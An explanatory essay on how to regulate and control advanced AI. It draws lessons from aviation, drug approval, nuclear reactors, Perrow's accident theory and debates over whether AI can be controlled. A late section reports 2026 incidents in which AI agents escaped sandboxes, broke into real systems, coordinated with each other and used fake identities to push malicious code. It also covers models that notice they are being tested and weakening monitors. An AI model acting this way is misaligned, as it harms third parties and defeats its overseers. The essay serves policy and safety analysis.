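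Airlines also needed a way to learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

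In the early 1960s, jets had several fatal accidents per million flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, puts the rate for commercial aircraft at one per 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* reports that the fatal accident rate fell 60% over two decades.

Counts of fatal air accidents in a single year depend heavily on definitions. IATA counted eight in 2025, while Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three. Airbus leaves out propeller aircraft. It also leaves out an Air India crash that killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause.

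Regulation doesn't account for all of the improvement. Airbus also credits better technology, although regulators made airlines install some of it. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Accident reporting is also less complete than aviation's reputation suggests. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports required for 2019 to 2023.

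### Medicines

Before 1962, an American drug company had to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer there, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe were already giving to pregnant women. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each time the 60 days started again. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia realised that the drug was harming unborn children. It injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given out tablets for what it called testing.

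Before 1962, a drug was approved automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. The law Congress passed that year required companies to wait for the FDA's approval and to prove through well-controlled studies that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Kelsey had stopped thalidomide by asking for evidence that the company didn't have. Under the new law, a company without the required evidence couldn't sell its drug, however long the FDA took.

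Companies collect this evidence in stages. After animal tests, they typically give a drug to a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then several hundred to several thousand, so a dangerous drug harms fewer people before someone notices. Trials can still miss rare effects. A trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one death if the drug kills one patient in 1,000, but only a 3% chance if it kills one in 100,000. Doctors and companies therefore have to keep reporting side effects after approval.

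Amodei estimates that getting a drug approved typically takes seven to eight years, and he worries that this will delay drugs that AI helps to discover. He wants faster approval for medicines and stricter approval for AI models. These positions are compatible if new medicines are becoming more predictable while AI is becoming more dangerous, but they also suit his company, which sells AI to drug developers.

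### Reactors

American utilities traditionally needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. They had to show how the plant would cope with a list of possible accidents, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. A thick containment building surrounded the reactor in case the other defences failed.

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, so little radiation escaped. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where operators had also cut the cooling. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had warned his colleagues about the Ohio incident, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

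Nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year to share such lessons and inspect each other's plants. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), reflects how the members saw themselves, because a bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) quotes an industry saying that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere".

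INPO's teams include staff from rival plants, and each plant gets a grade. The public doesn't see the grades, but the chief executives hear them at a meeting with their peers, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. Emergency shutdowns at a typical American reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000.

But peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and the top executives left. Rees concludes that the industry's self-regulation depended on the backing of a government regulator. INPO membership is also voluntary, and Futurism, citing E&E News, reports that several nuclear startups are avoiding requests to join.

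*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) applies Rees's idea to AI. Bhardwaj thinks the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, since reckless behaviour by one may push the others to follow. He wants them to regulate themselves before an accident destroys their credibility, in addition to whatever governments do. CNAS, a Washington research group, similarly warned in 2025 that one large AI disaster could set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set back nuclear power.

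AI companies have a weaker reason to help each other than the utilities had. Most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies, so one that helped another run its reactor well lost no customers. An AI company that shares a safety method may be helping a rival, and the customers of a company that had an accident could switch to another model. Competition makes such cooperation harder but not impossible, since airlines compete and still share safety data.

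### Why these controls worked

Aircraft, medicines and reactors differ in many ways, but four conditions helped people bring all of them under operating control.

- Most failures were bounded. A crash or a bad drug trial is terrible for the victims, but everyone else survives to learn from it. The worst nuclear accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, involved a reactor without a full containment building.
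- People reported mistakes honestly, because reporting was mandatory or because they could do it without punishment.
- Designs stayed the same long enough for a lesson from one aircraft or reactor to apply to the next.
- A regulator could refuse permission, and the company had to supply the evidence.

Many AI accidents also cause limited harm, like the electrical fires that insurers learned from. But a model that helps someone make a contagious pathogen, or that copies itself beyond its operators' reach, might cause harm with no such limit.

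### Approval, safety cases and incident reports

The most direct way to copy these industries would be to have an agency approve AI models before release, as the FDA does for medicines. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, conclude that a simple copy would fit AI badly. The regulated product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, and different companies may train, adapt and deploy the same model. Ezell and Carpenter think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could solve some of these problems.

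*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation, after some preparatory steps. It notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. These approvals show that regulators can judge AI with a narrow purpose, such as finding strokes on a brain scan, but not that they could judge a general-purpose model.

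Others propose safety cases, which leave more of the method to the developer. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. The first argument is the easiest to test, but developers will no longer be able to make it as models improve.

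A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for over 30 years, and had missed the danger that probably destroyed it.

Incident reporting has made more progress. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But the TWA and Three Mile Island accidents both followed near misses that would have been easy to dismiss. A system closer to NASA's would let engineers confidentially report near misses, such as an agent trying to use a password it wasn't supposed to have, and would share the lessons with other companies.

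### Europe's approach

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to apply product-safety law to AI. It bans a few uses and puts duties on companies with "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run power grids. Before selling such a system, its maker must manage the risks, keep records and ensure that people can oversee it. In most cases the maker checks its own compliance and adds the CE mark, which is also used on toys and appliances. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review (2026), reports that legislators have postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

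The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. If a company uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train one, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks. The company must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

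But the companies don't need permission to release a model, so the rules are closer to those for toys than to those for medicines. The regulator has to find a reason to act, whereas the FDA can simply withhold approval.

### Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the American government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. His November essay goes further. As reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), companies would have to assess risks each time they started training a leading model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, under a defined procedure meant to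 prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies, with roughly the same access as employees. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a commentary for investors, compares them to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks. To slow self-improvement, Amodei proposes that developers wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the wait as 60 to 90 days. Amodei would also slow progress across the industry, and Parekh reports that he now prefers to do this by stopping models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. In September he had also considered limiting the compute used for research.

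Parekh describes the combined plan as close to a licence to train. It resembles a permit to build a reactor more than an aircraft certificate, because the government could step in before a dangerous model exists. Stepping in that early makes sense if a model can do harm inside the laboratory, as the agents that escaped from test environments did.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and put off training its next model from November to January. Parekh adds that OpenAI disclosed a pause in September in training its most capable models. Amodei warns against relying on such steps, since a single company that refuses to follow them can put the public at risk. He wants every company to wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's shorter period suggests he thinks one company can't go that far alone.

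The current American arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September the heads of several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which promises internal controls, independent audits and board supervision. President Trump called it "morally binding". Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective means of enforcement, and the history of Peach Bottom supports this objection.

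David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is partly about cost. VandeHei and Allen quote his complaint that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's rules, but that the rules do "not work at all" for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves. The June proposal's compute threshold would answer this complaint by exempting most of those models, but it could also exempt small models that someone has adapted to remove their safeguards, which may be dangerous.

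### Knowing what to test

Aircraft regulators can specify how strong a wing must be, but there is no agreed specification for a safe general-purpose model, which might draft letters, write software and advise patients. Supporters of approval reply that regulators can test for a few severe dangers instead of judging every use, as Amodei proposes. This is fairly practical for misuse. For example, testers can check whether novices get further with a difficult biology task with the model's help. Loss of control is harder to test for, because the danger may arise in a situation that nobody thought to include in the tests.

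Aviation and nuclear regulators did not start with good specifications either. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* notes that many nuclear rules came from accidents. AI regulators could also improve their rules through experience, as long as early failures cause only limited harm.

Developers also replace their models within months, while an airliner may stay in production for decades. An approval process that took seven years would be useless for a model that is out of date in one. But regulators do have ways to deal with frequent changes. Makers of flu vaccines change the strains most years without repeating every trial. Since 2022 American law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so the maker doesn't have to apply again for each one. An AI regulator could approve a company's methods in the same way and re-examine the model only when its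 abilities changed a lot. However, large and unexpected changes in ability are common in AI, and the regulator would have to notice them.

The most serious objection is that tests may not predict how a model will behave in use. Engineers trust a wing test because metal obeys the same physics in the test hall and in the air. No comparable theory connects a model's answers in a test to its behaviour with new tools and millions of users, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

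Drug regulators face a milder version of this problem. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Regulators and drug makers therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval and withdraw them when necessary. AI companies can also release a model to a few users first, monitor it and withdraw it if necessary, but not if they publish its weights. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence of safety before publication.

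### Who knows enough to refuse?

Companies usually know much more about their products than regulators do. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. New software could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, and Boeing employees misled the FAA about how it worked. Two 737 MAXs crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX for about 20 months in the United States and longer in some other countries.

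Kelsey's experience suggests that a regulator doesn't always need to know more than the company. When she first refused to approve thalidomide, she did not know that it caused birth defects. She only had to recognise that the company's evidence was inadequate, and the law let her keep refusing approval for that reason. Putting the burden of proof on AI companies would give their regulator the same advantage, but the regulator would still need experts who could recognise a weak argument or notice missing data.

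Evaluators inside the companies would help with that if they stayed independent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, pays them itself and moves them after a few years so they don't become too close to the staff. AI evaluators whom the company chose and paid would be more like the Boeing employees who certified the MAX.

An agency also needs enough staff. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced budget and staff cuts just as technology companies were pushing for more reactors. An AI regulator would have to compete for experts with some of the world's richest companies, so Congress would probably have to let it pay far more than ordinary government salaries.

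Amodei doesn't expect the comparison with aircraft to hold indefinitely. In June he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter rules than those he was proposing. Five months later he called for a power to block training.

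## Are some systems impossible to keep under control?

Safety rules for aircraft, medicines and reactors are based on the idea that people can keep a dangerous technology under control if they take enough care. Some writers think care is not enough for certain systems, either because of how their parts fit together or because nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI.

### Normal accidents

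The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after Three Mile Island. The stuck valve there was one of several small faults that together baffled the operators. Maintenance workers had left two other valves closed, so the emergency pumps could not send water to the steam generators, and a repair tag covered one of the lights that would have shown the valves were closed. Another light made the stuck valve appear shut, because it showed only that the control panel had sent the signal to shut it.

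In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow explained such events by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The opposite is a linear system, such as an assembly line, where a broken machine holds up the next one and everybody can see why. A system is tightly coupled if its processes, once started, have to continue on a fixed schedule, with little slack for delays or substitutions. According to AHRQ PSNet, an American government website on patient safety, many health care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. For example, a surgeon can't put off the rest of an operation the way a clinic can rebook a patient.

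Perrow argued that if a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. He called this a normal accident because it comes from the nature of the system, not because it happens often. Extra safety devices may not prevent it, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Management can't easily prevent it either, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately.

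Perrow placed technologies and organisations on a grid, of which these are examples:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways, shipping | Nuclear power, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, recombinant DNA |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Mines, universities, research companies |

He would have abandoned only some of the technologies in the top right corner, because he also considered how many people an accident could kill and how costly it would be to do without each technology. These were nuclear weapons and nuclear power, whose risks he thought outweighed any reasonable benefit. He would have restricted shipping and recombinant DNA, which were too useful to give up but could be made safer with considerable effort. He was willing to tolerate aircraft, chemical plants, dams and mines, because the people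 who ran them already corrected many of their own faults and could improve further at modest cost.

Some of these judgements were shaky. Perrow had put chemical plants in his most tolerable group, but in December 1984, the year his book came out, a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. He had also expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade, and Chernobyl followed in 1986. But in *Normal Accidents*, published in The Montreal Review, he says that neither Chernobyl nor the 2011 accident at Fukushima was a normal accident, because in a normal accident everyone is trying hard to be safe. If so, more care could have prevented the two worst accidents in the history of nuclear power, and they support his view that reactors are dangerous but not his explanation of why.

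### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow. Air traffic controllers, an electricity company and the crews of two American aircraft carriers all ran complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. The researchers called them high-reliability organisations.

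On a carrier, officers normally give orders by rank, but during flight operations decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. The crew switches between central and local control, which Perrow thought an organisation could hardly do. The Navy also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. Commanders on the USS *Carl Vinson* commended a sailor the day after he reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in, even though they had diverted airborne aircraft to shore until someone found it.

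People can also change the system itself. Perrow accepted that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled, which is part of how flying became so safe.

However, the Berkeley researchers picked organisations that were already successful, and a carrier crew can practise the same landing thousands of times. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, looked for a harder test. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he applied both theories to the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. The armed forces had discipline, money, backup systems and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident, and no weapon had caused a nuclear explosion by mistake. If the Berkeley researchers were right, Sagan should have found few close calls in the records.

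He found many, and some came from the safeguards. The Air Force kept an armed B-52 bomber flying near its radar station at Thule, in Greenland, so that if headquarters lost contact with the station, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the station or a bomb had gone off, headquarters would have lost contact with the station and the bomber at once, as it would in a real attack.

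Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that military organisations often hid near misses or explained them away, so they learned less than they could have. La Porte and others could point out that no accidental nuclear war had happened, but a few decades without one is weak evidence of safety, because a moderately dangerous system could have avoided war that long by luck.

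### Where AI belongs on the grid

Advanced AI is interactively complex, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its weights. How tightly coupled it is depends on how people use it. A chatbot that drafts a letter is loosely coupled, like a university, because someone can read the letter before sending it. If an agent changes a bank's live systems without approval, the coupling is tight, as in a reactor.

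A company therefore moves its AI up Perrow's grid when it removes a human approval step to save time. It can move the AI back down by adding delays, keeping backups and giving each agent its own isolated system. Amodei's proposal to wait before letting a much more capable model help build the next one would loosen the coupling in AI research itself. Perrow's method would probably lead to tolerating the AI that writes letters, but restricting or forbidding an agent that could shut down a power grid faster than anyone could intervene.

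### Can mathematics rule out control?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021) that no procedure can guarantee control of a superintelligence. They start from a best case, in which people have written perfectly reliable rules against harming humans in a programming language. They then use Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run forever.

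Turing's proof works by contradiction. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applied it to the program's own text and then did the opposite of whatever the procedure predicted. The prediction would be wrong, so the procedure can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
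2. Take any harmless program, and write a new one that runs it and then, if it halts, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if, and only if, the original program halts.
4. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

A superintelligence could in principle run any program, so Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could always tell whether it would do harm.

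The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that has to work for every possible program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), which applies similar mathematics to military robots, notes that the halting problem does not rule out correct answers for some programs. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and launch a missile if it finds one. Nobody could have proved that this program was safe until Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994 that there are no counterexamples.

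A checker can also be useful without deciding every case, for example by approving only the programs it can prove safe and rejecting all others, including some harmless ones. Programmers already work this way when they need very dependable software. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification. They had designed seL4 with the proof in mind, and could not have done the same for an arbitrary program.

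Nobody has a similar proof for a leading AI model. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved some safety properties of experimental neural networks for preventing aircraft collisions, but each network had only 300 internal units. Nobody can even define "do not harm people" precisely enough to prove that a chatbot obeys it. The practical difficulty comes from the size of the models and the vagueness of the goal, not from the halting problem.

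Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully predict, explain or verify what a more intelligent AI will do, and therefore cannot fully control it. He also sees a conflict between obedience and safety. If a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop, a completely obedient car brakes in the middle of the motorway. A more intelligent car waits for a safe place, and one that overrides the passenger's wishes might stop at a gym because it judges that the passenger needs exercise. The passenger has less control as the car uses more of its own judgement.

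Operating control does not require a system to obey every conceivable order. Yampolskiy's one strict counterexample to complete control is the order "Disobey!", which no machine can obey, but no human employee can obey it either, and employers still manage their staff well enough. His argument about the burden of proof is more persuasive. He thinks people who want to build advanced AI should first show that they can control it, much as Frances Kelsey required evidence from the makers of thalidomide.

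### Gorillas, evolution and AI

An AI agent might look for a way around its controls, which even an unpredictable nuclear reactor doesn't do. Some people therefore think that other animals are a better comparison for AI than any tool. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the "gorilla problem". Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but the human line became much more intelligent, and gorillas now depend on us for their survival even though they are stronger. People could end up in the gorillas' position if they build machines much more intelligent than themselves.

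The obvious difference from AI is that gorillas did not design humans. They couldn't test us, choose what we wanted or decide not to make us, and natural selection had shaped us to look after ourselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that humans owe their power to technology and institutions more than to raw intelligence, and that people can use AI to increase that power. Their argument is less reassuring if AI agents run much of that technology and many of those institutions.

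Russell doesn't conclude that control is impossible. He wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. The gorilla comparison explains why greater intelligence could be dangerous, but one pair of species isn't enough to estimate how likely the danger is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use evolution to argue that training may not produce the aims developers want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that natural selection favoured people who had more descendants, yet people invented contraception. Similarly, a model trained to be helpful might end up pursuing a goal that coincided with helpfulness only during training.

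The philosopher William MacAskill replied that evolution had no goal of making humans keep wanting descendants in new circumstances, whereas developers can train and test a model in many situations to make its aims hold up. This advantage depends on whether tests reveal what a model would do outside them.

### Only one try

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers may not be able to learn from the first serious failure. Their argument has three main premises. A superintelligent AI with the wrong aims could take power irreversibly. Tests on weaker AI can't fully reproduce that situation, because a weaker AI has no real chance of taking power. And engineers rarely get something this difficult right at the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares support the argument with examples from three kinds of engineering in which mistakes are hard to correct.

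A space probe is out of reach after launch, so engineers must find its faults beforehand. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Engineers knew how to fix that mistake but discovered it too late.

Nuclear reactors can be controlled only within a narrow margin. They are controllable because about 0.65% of the neutrons appear several seconds late. If every neutron appeared immediately, and each generation of neutrons was 0.1% larger than the one before and lasted a ten-thousandth of a second, power would rise about 22,000-fold in one second. The late neutrons slow that rise to one or two per cent a second, which leaves time to move the control rods. If growth exceeds 0.65% per generation, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can rise faster than anyone can respond. Yudkowsky and Soares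 expect AI that improves itself to be similarly fast and self-reinforcing, but nobody knows at what point it would become too fast to control.

In computer security, a program can work for millions of ordinary users and still fail when an attacker searches for an unusual input that breaks it. An AI trying to escape its controls would search for weaknesses in the same way, so ordinary testing would underestimate the danger.

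Engineers sometimes succeed on their only try. NASA counted 344 places where a single fault could have ruined the James Webb Space Telescope, which operates too far from Earth for astronauts to repair it. It launched in December 2021 and unfolded correctly. But its engineers understood the physics and had decades of experience with other spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares would point out that AI developers have no comparable theory of how a model will behave.

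Other critics question whether there will be only one try. In a 2025 review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the argument depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, for which the book offers little support. If abilities rise gradually, weaker systems will fail first, and people can learn from those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers will learn something from weaker systems, but doubt that the lessons will still hold for an AI that could defeat humanity. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how fast AI will improve, and partly about whether a model that behaves well when it is weak will keep doing so as it grows stronger.

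### A one-in-a-million failure

Even a very reliable agent will fail if people use it often enough. Suppose each task carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one such failure is then about 63% over a million tasks (1 − 0.999999^1,000,000) and more than 99.99% over ten million.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the damage a failure would do. If a failure corrupts files that cost $1,000 to restore, the average cost is a tenth of a cent per task, which most businesses would accept. If a failure could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a 63% chance is far too high. To bring it down to 1% over a million tasks, the failure rate would have to be about one in 100 million. Testers would need roughly 300 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was that low.

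Copies of one model may not fail independently, because they have the same weights. Suppose a million copies each do one task in a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the average number is one, the chance of at least one is 63%, and the chance of 11 or more is about one in 100 million. In the extreme case, the copies fail only if some rare event occurs, such as a strange story in the news, and then they all fail at once. If that event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening that day, the average number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure is only one in a million. A hospital or a bank can plan for an occasional failure much more easily than for all its agents failing together.

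Shared faults also weaken backups. A second AI monitor, like an aircraft's backup system, helps most if it fails independently of the first. If the two are copies of the same model and always miss the same actions, the second adds nothing. Jensen Huang's plan to surround each capable agent with other agents that monitor it would therefore work better if the monitors were different models.

### Agents that got out in 2026

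Several AI agents did things in 2026 that their operators had not intended. By 5 August, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) had counted at least four disclosures of such behaviour in a month.

The most serious incident happened during tests of OpenAI's models in July. The company was measuring their hacking ability in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got onto the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and they were mainly trying to cheat on the tests by finding answers elsewhere.

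Parts of the incident look like a normal accident. OpenAI had given agents in the sandboxes access to an internal service for installing software. The agents also used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although most were supposed to work alone. One agent had doubts about attacking a real company but continued after another agent gave it permission. Their failures were clearly linked but not identical, since some agents read the messages and refused to take part.

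Ordinary mistakes also contributed. An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July did not realise what it meant. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Better organisation could have prevented much of the damage, as the Berkeley researchers would expect.

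Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then concluded that it was not. A newer research model stopped once it realised its target was real.

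Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' aims, and it found no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This suggests such behaviour was rare, although Anthropic was investigating its own product and had missed a case in its earlier search.

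The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a worse experience with Mythos 5. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade the person in charge to accept it, but that person refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so this was not a sandbox escape, and it found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that in several cases whether the agents succeeded had depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier to stop them.

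One possible excuse is that the agent thought its targets were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found this excuse insufficient. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less often.

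These incidents somewhat support the critics of the one-try argument, because people noticed the failures and responded. OpenAI tightened its controls and put its largest planned training run on hold. But the argument concerns an AI that could stop people from responding, and nothing in these incidents suggests that the agents could have done that.

### Do the tests measure the real behaviour?

Tests suggest that newer Claude models are better behaved. For *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but then misbehaved far less often than earlier models. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec,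 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found that simple measures, such as explaining the sandbox's rules to the model, reduced how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

This is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still far above one in a million. At that rate, an agent that met 22 equally tempting situations would have about an even chance of misbehaving at least once. Ordinary work should present far fewer such temptations, because the researchers deliberately weakened the sandboxes.

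The results are harder to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless during a test and behave differently in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in AISI's tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a safety test. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result.

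Anthropic looked for such an effect in the model's internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The direction matters because a model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody real will get hurt, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in AISI's exercise.

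AISI writes that developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended, so people need to monitor them in use as well as test them beforehand. But monitors often depend on reading an agent's reasoning, and AISI finds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

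## Can the development of a valuable technology be stopped?

If developers can't guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, they could delay building the most capable ones or never build them. Many people think developers don't really have this option. They argue that somebody will always build a technology if it is valuable enough, so a developer who holds back only leaves the work to a less careful rival.

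### Why stopping might be impossible

In his 1955 magazine article *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann gave three reasons why bans on particular technologies would fail. First, useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can separate them for long, and even military secrecy lasts perhaps five years. Second, a country that broke a ban might gain a military advantage, so the ban would need worldwide enforcement. Countries could create an authority powerful enough to enforce it only if they had already settled their disputes. Third, a ban on invention would go against the spirit of the industrial age. He thought people might accept such a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened.

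In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul used "technique" for any method people adopt because it is efficient, from machines to ways of running an office. He thought people still choose, but under so much pressure to pick the most efficient method that the choice is hardly free.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, attributes this pressure to military and economic competition. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a new technology only opens a door, and competition "forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from the technology, the others must adopt it too or risk losing their resources to that group.

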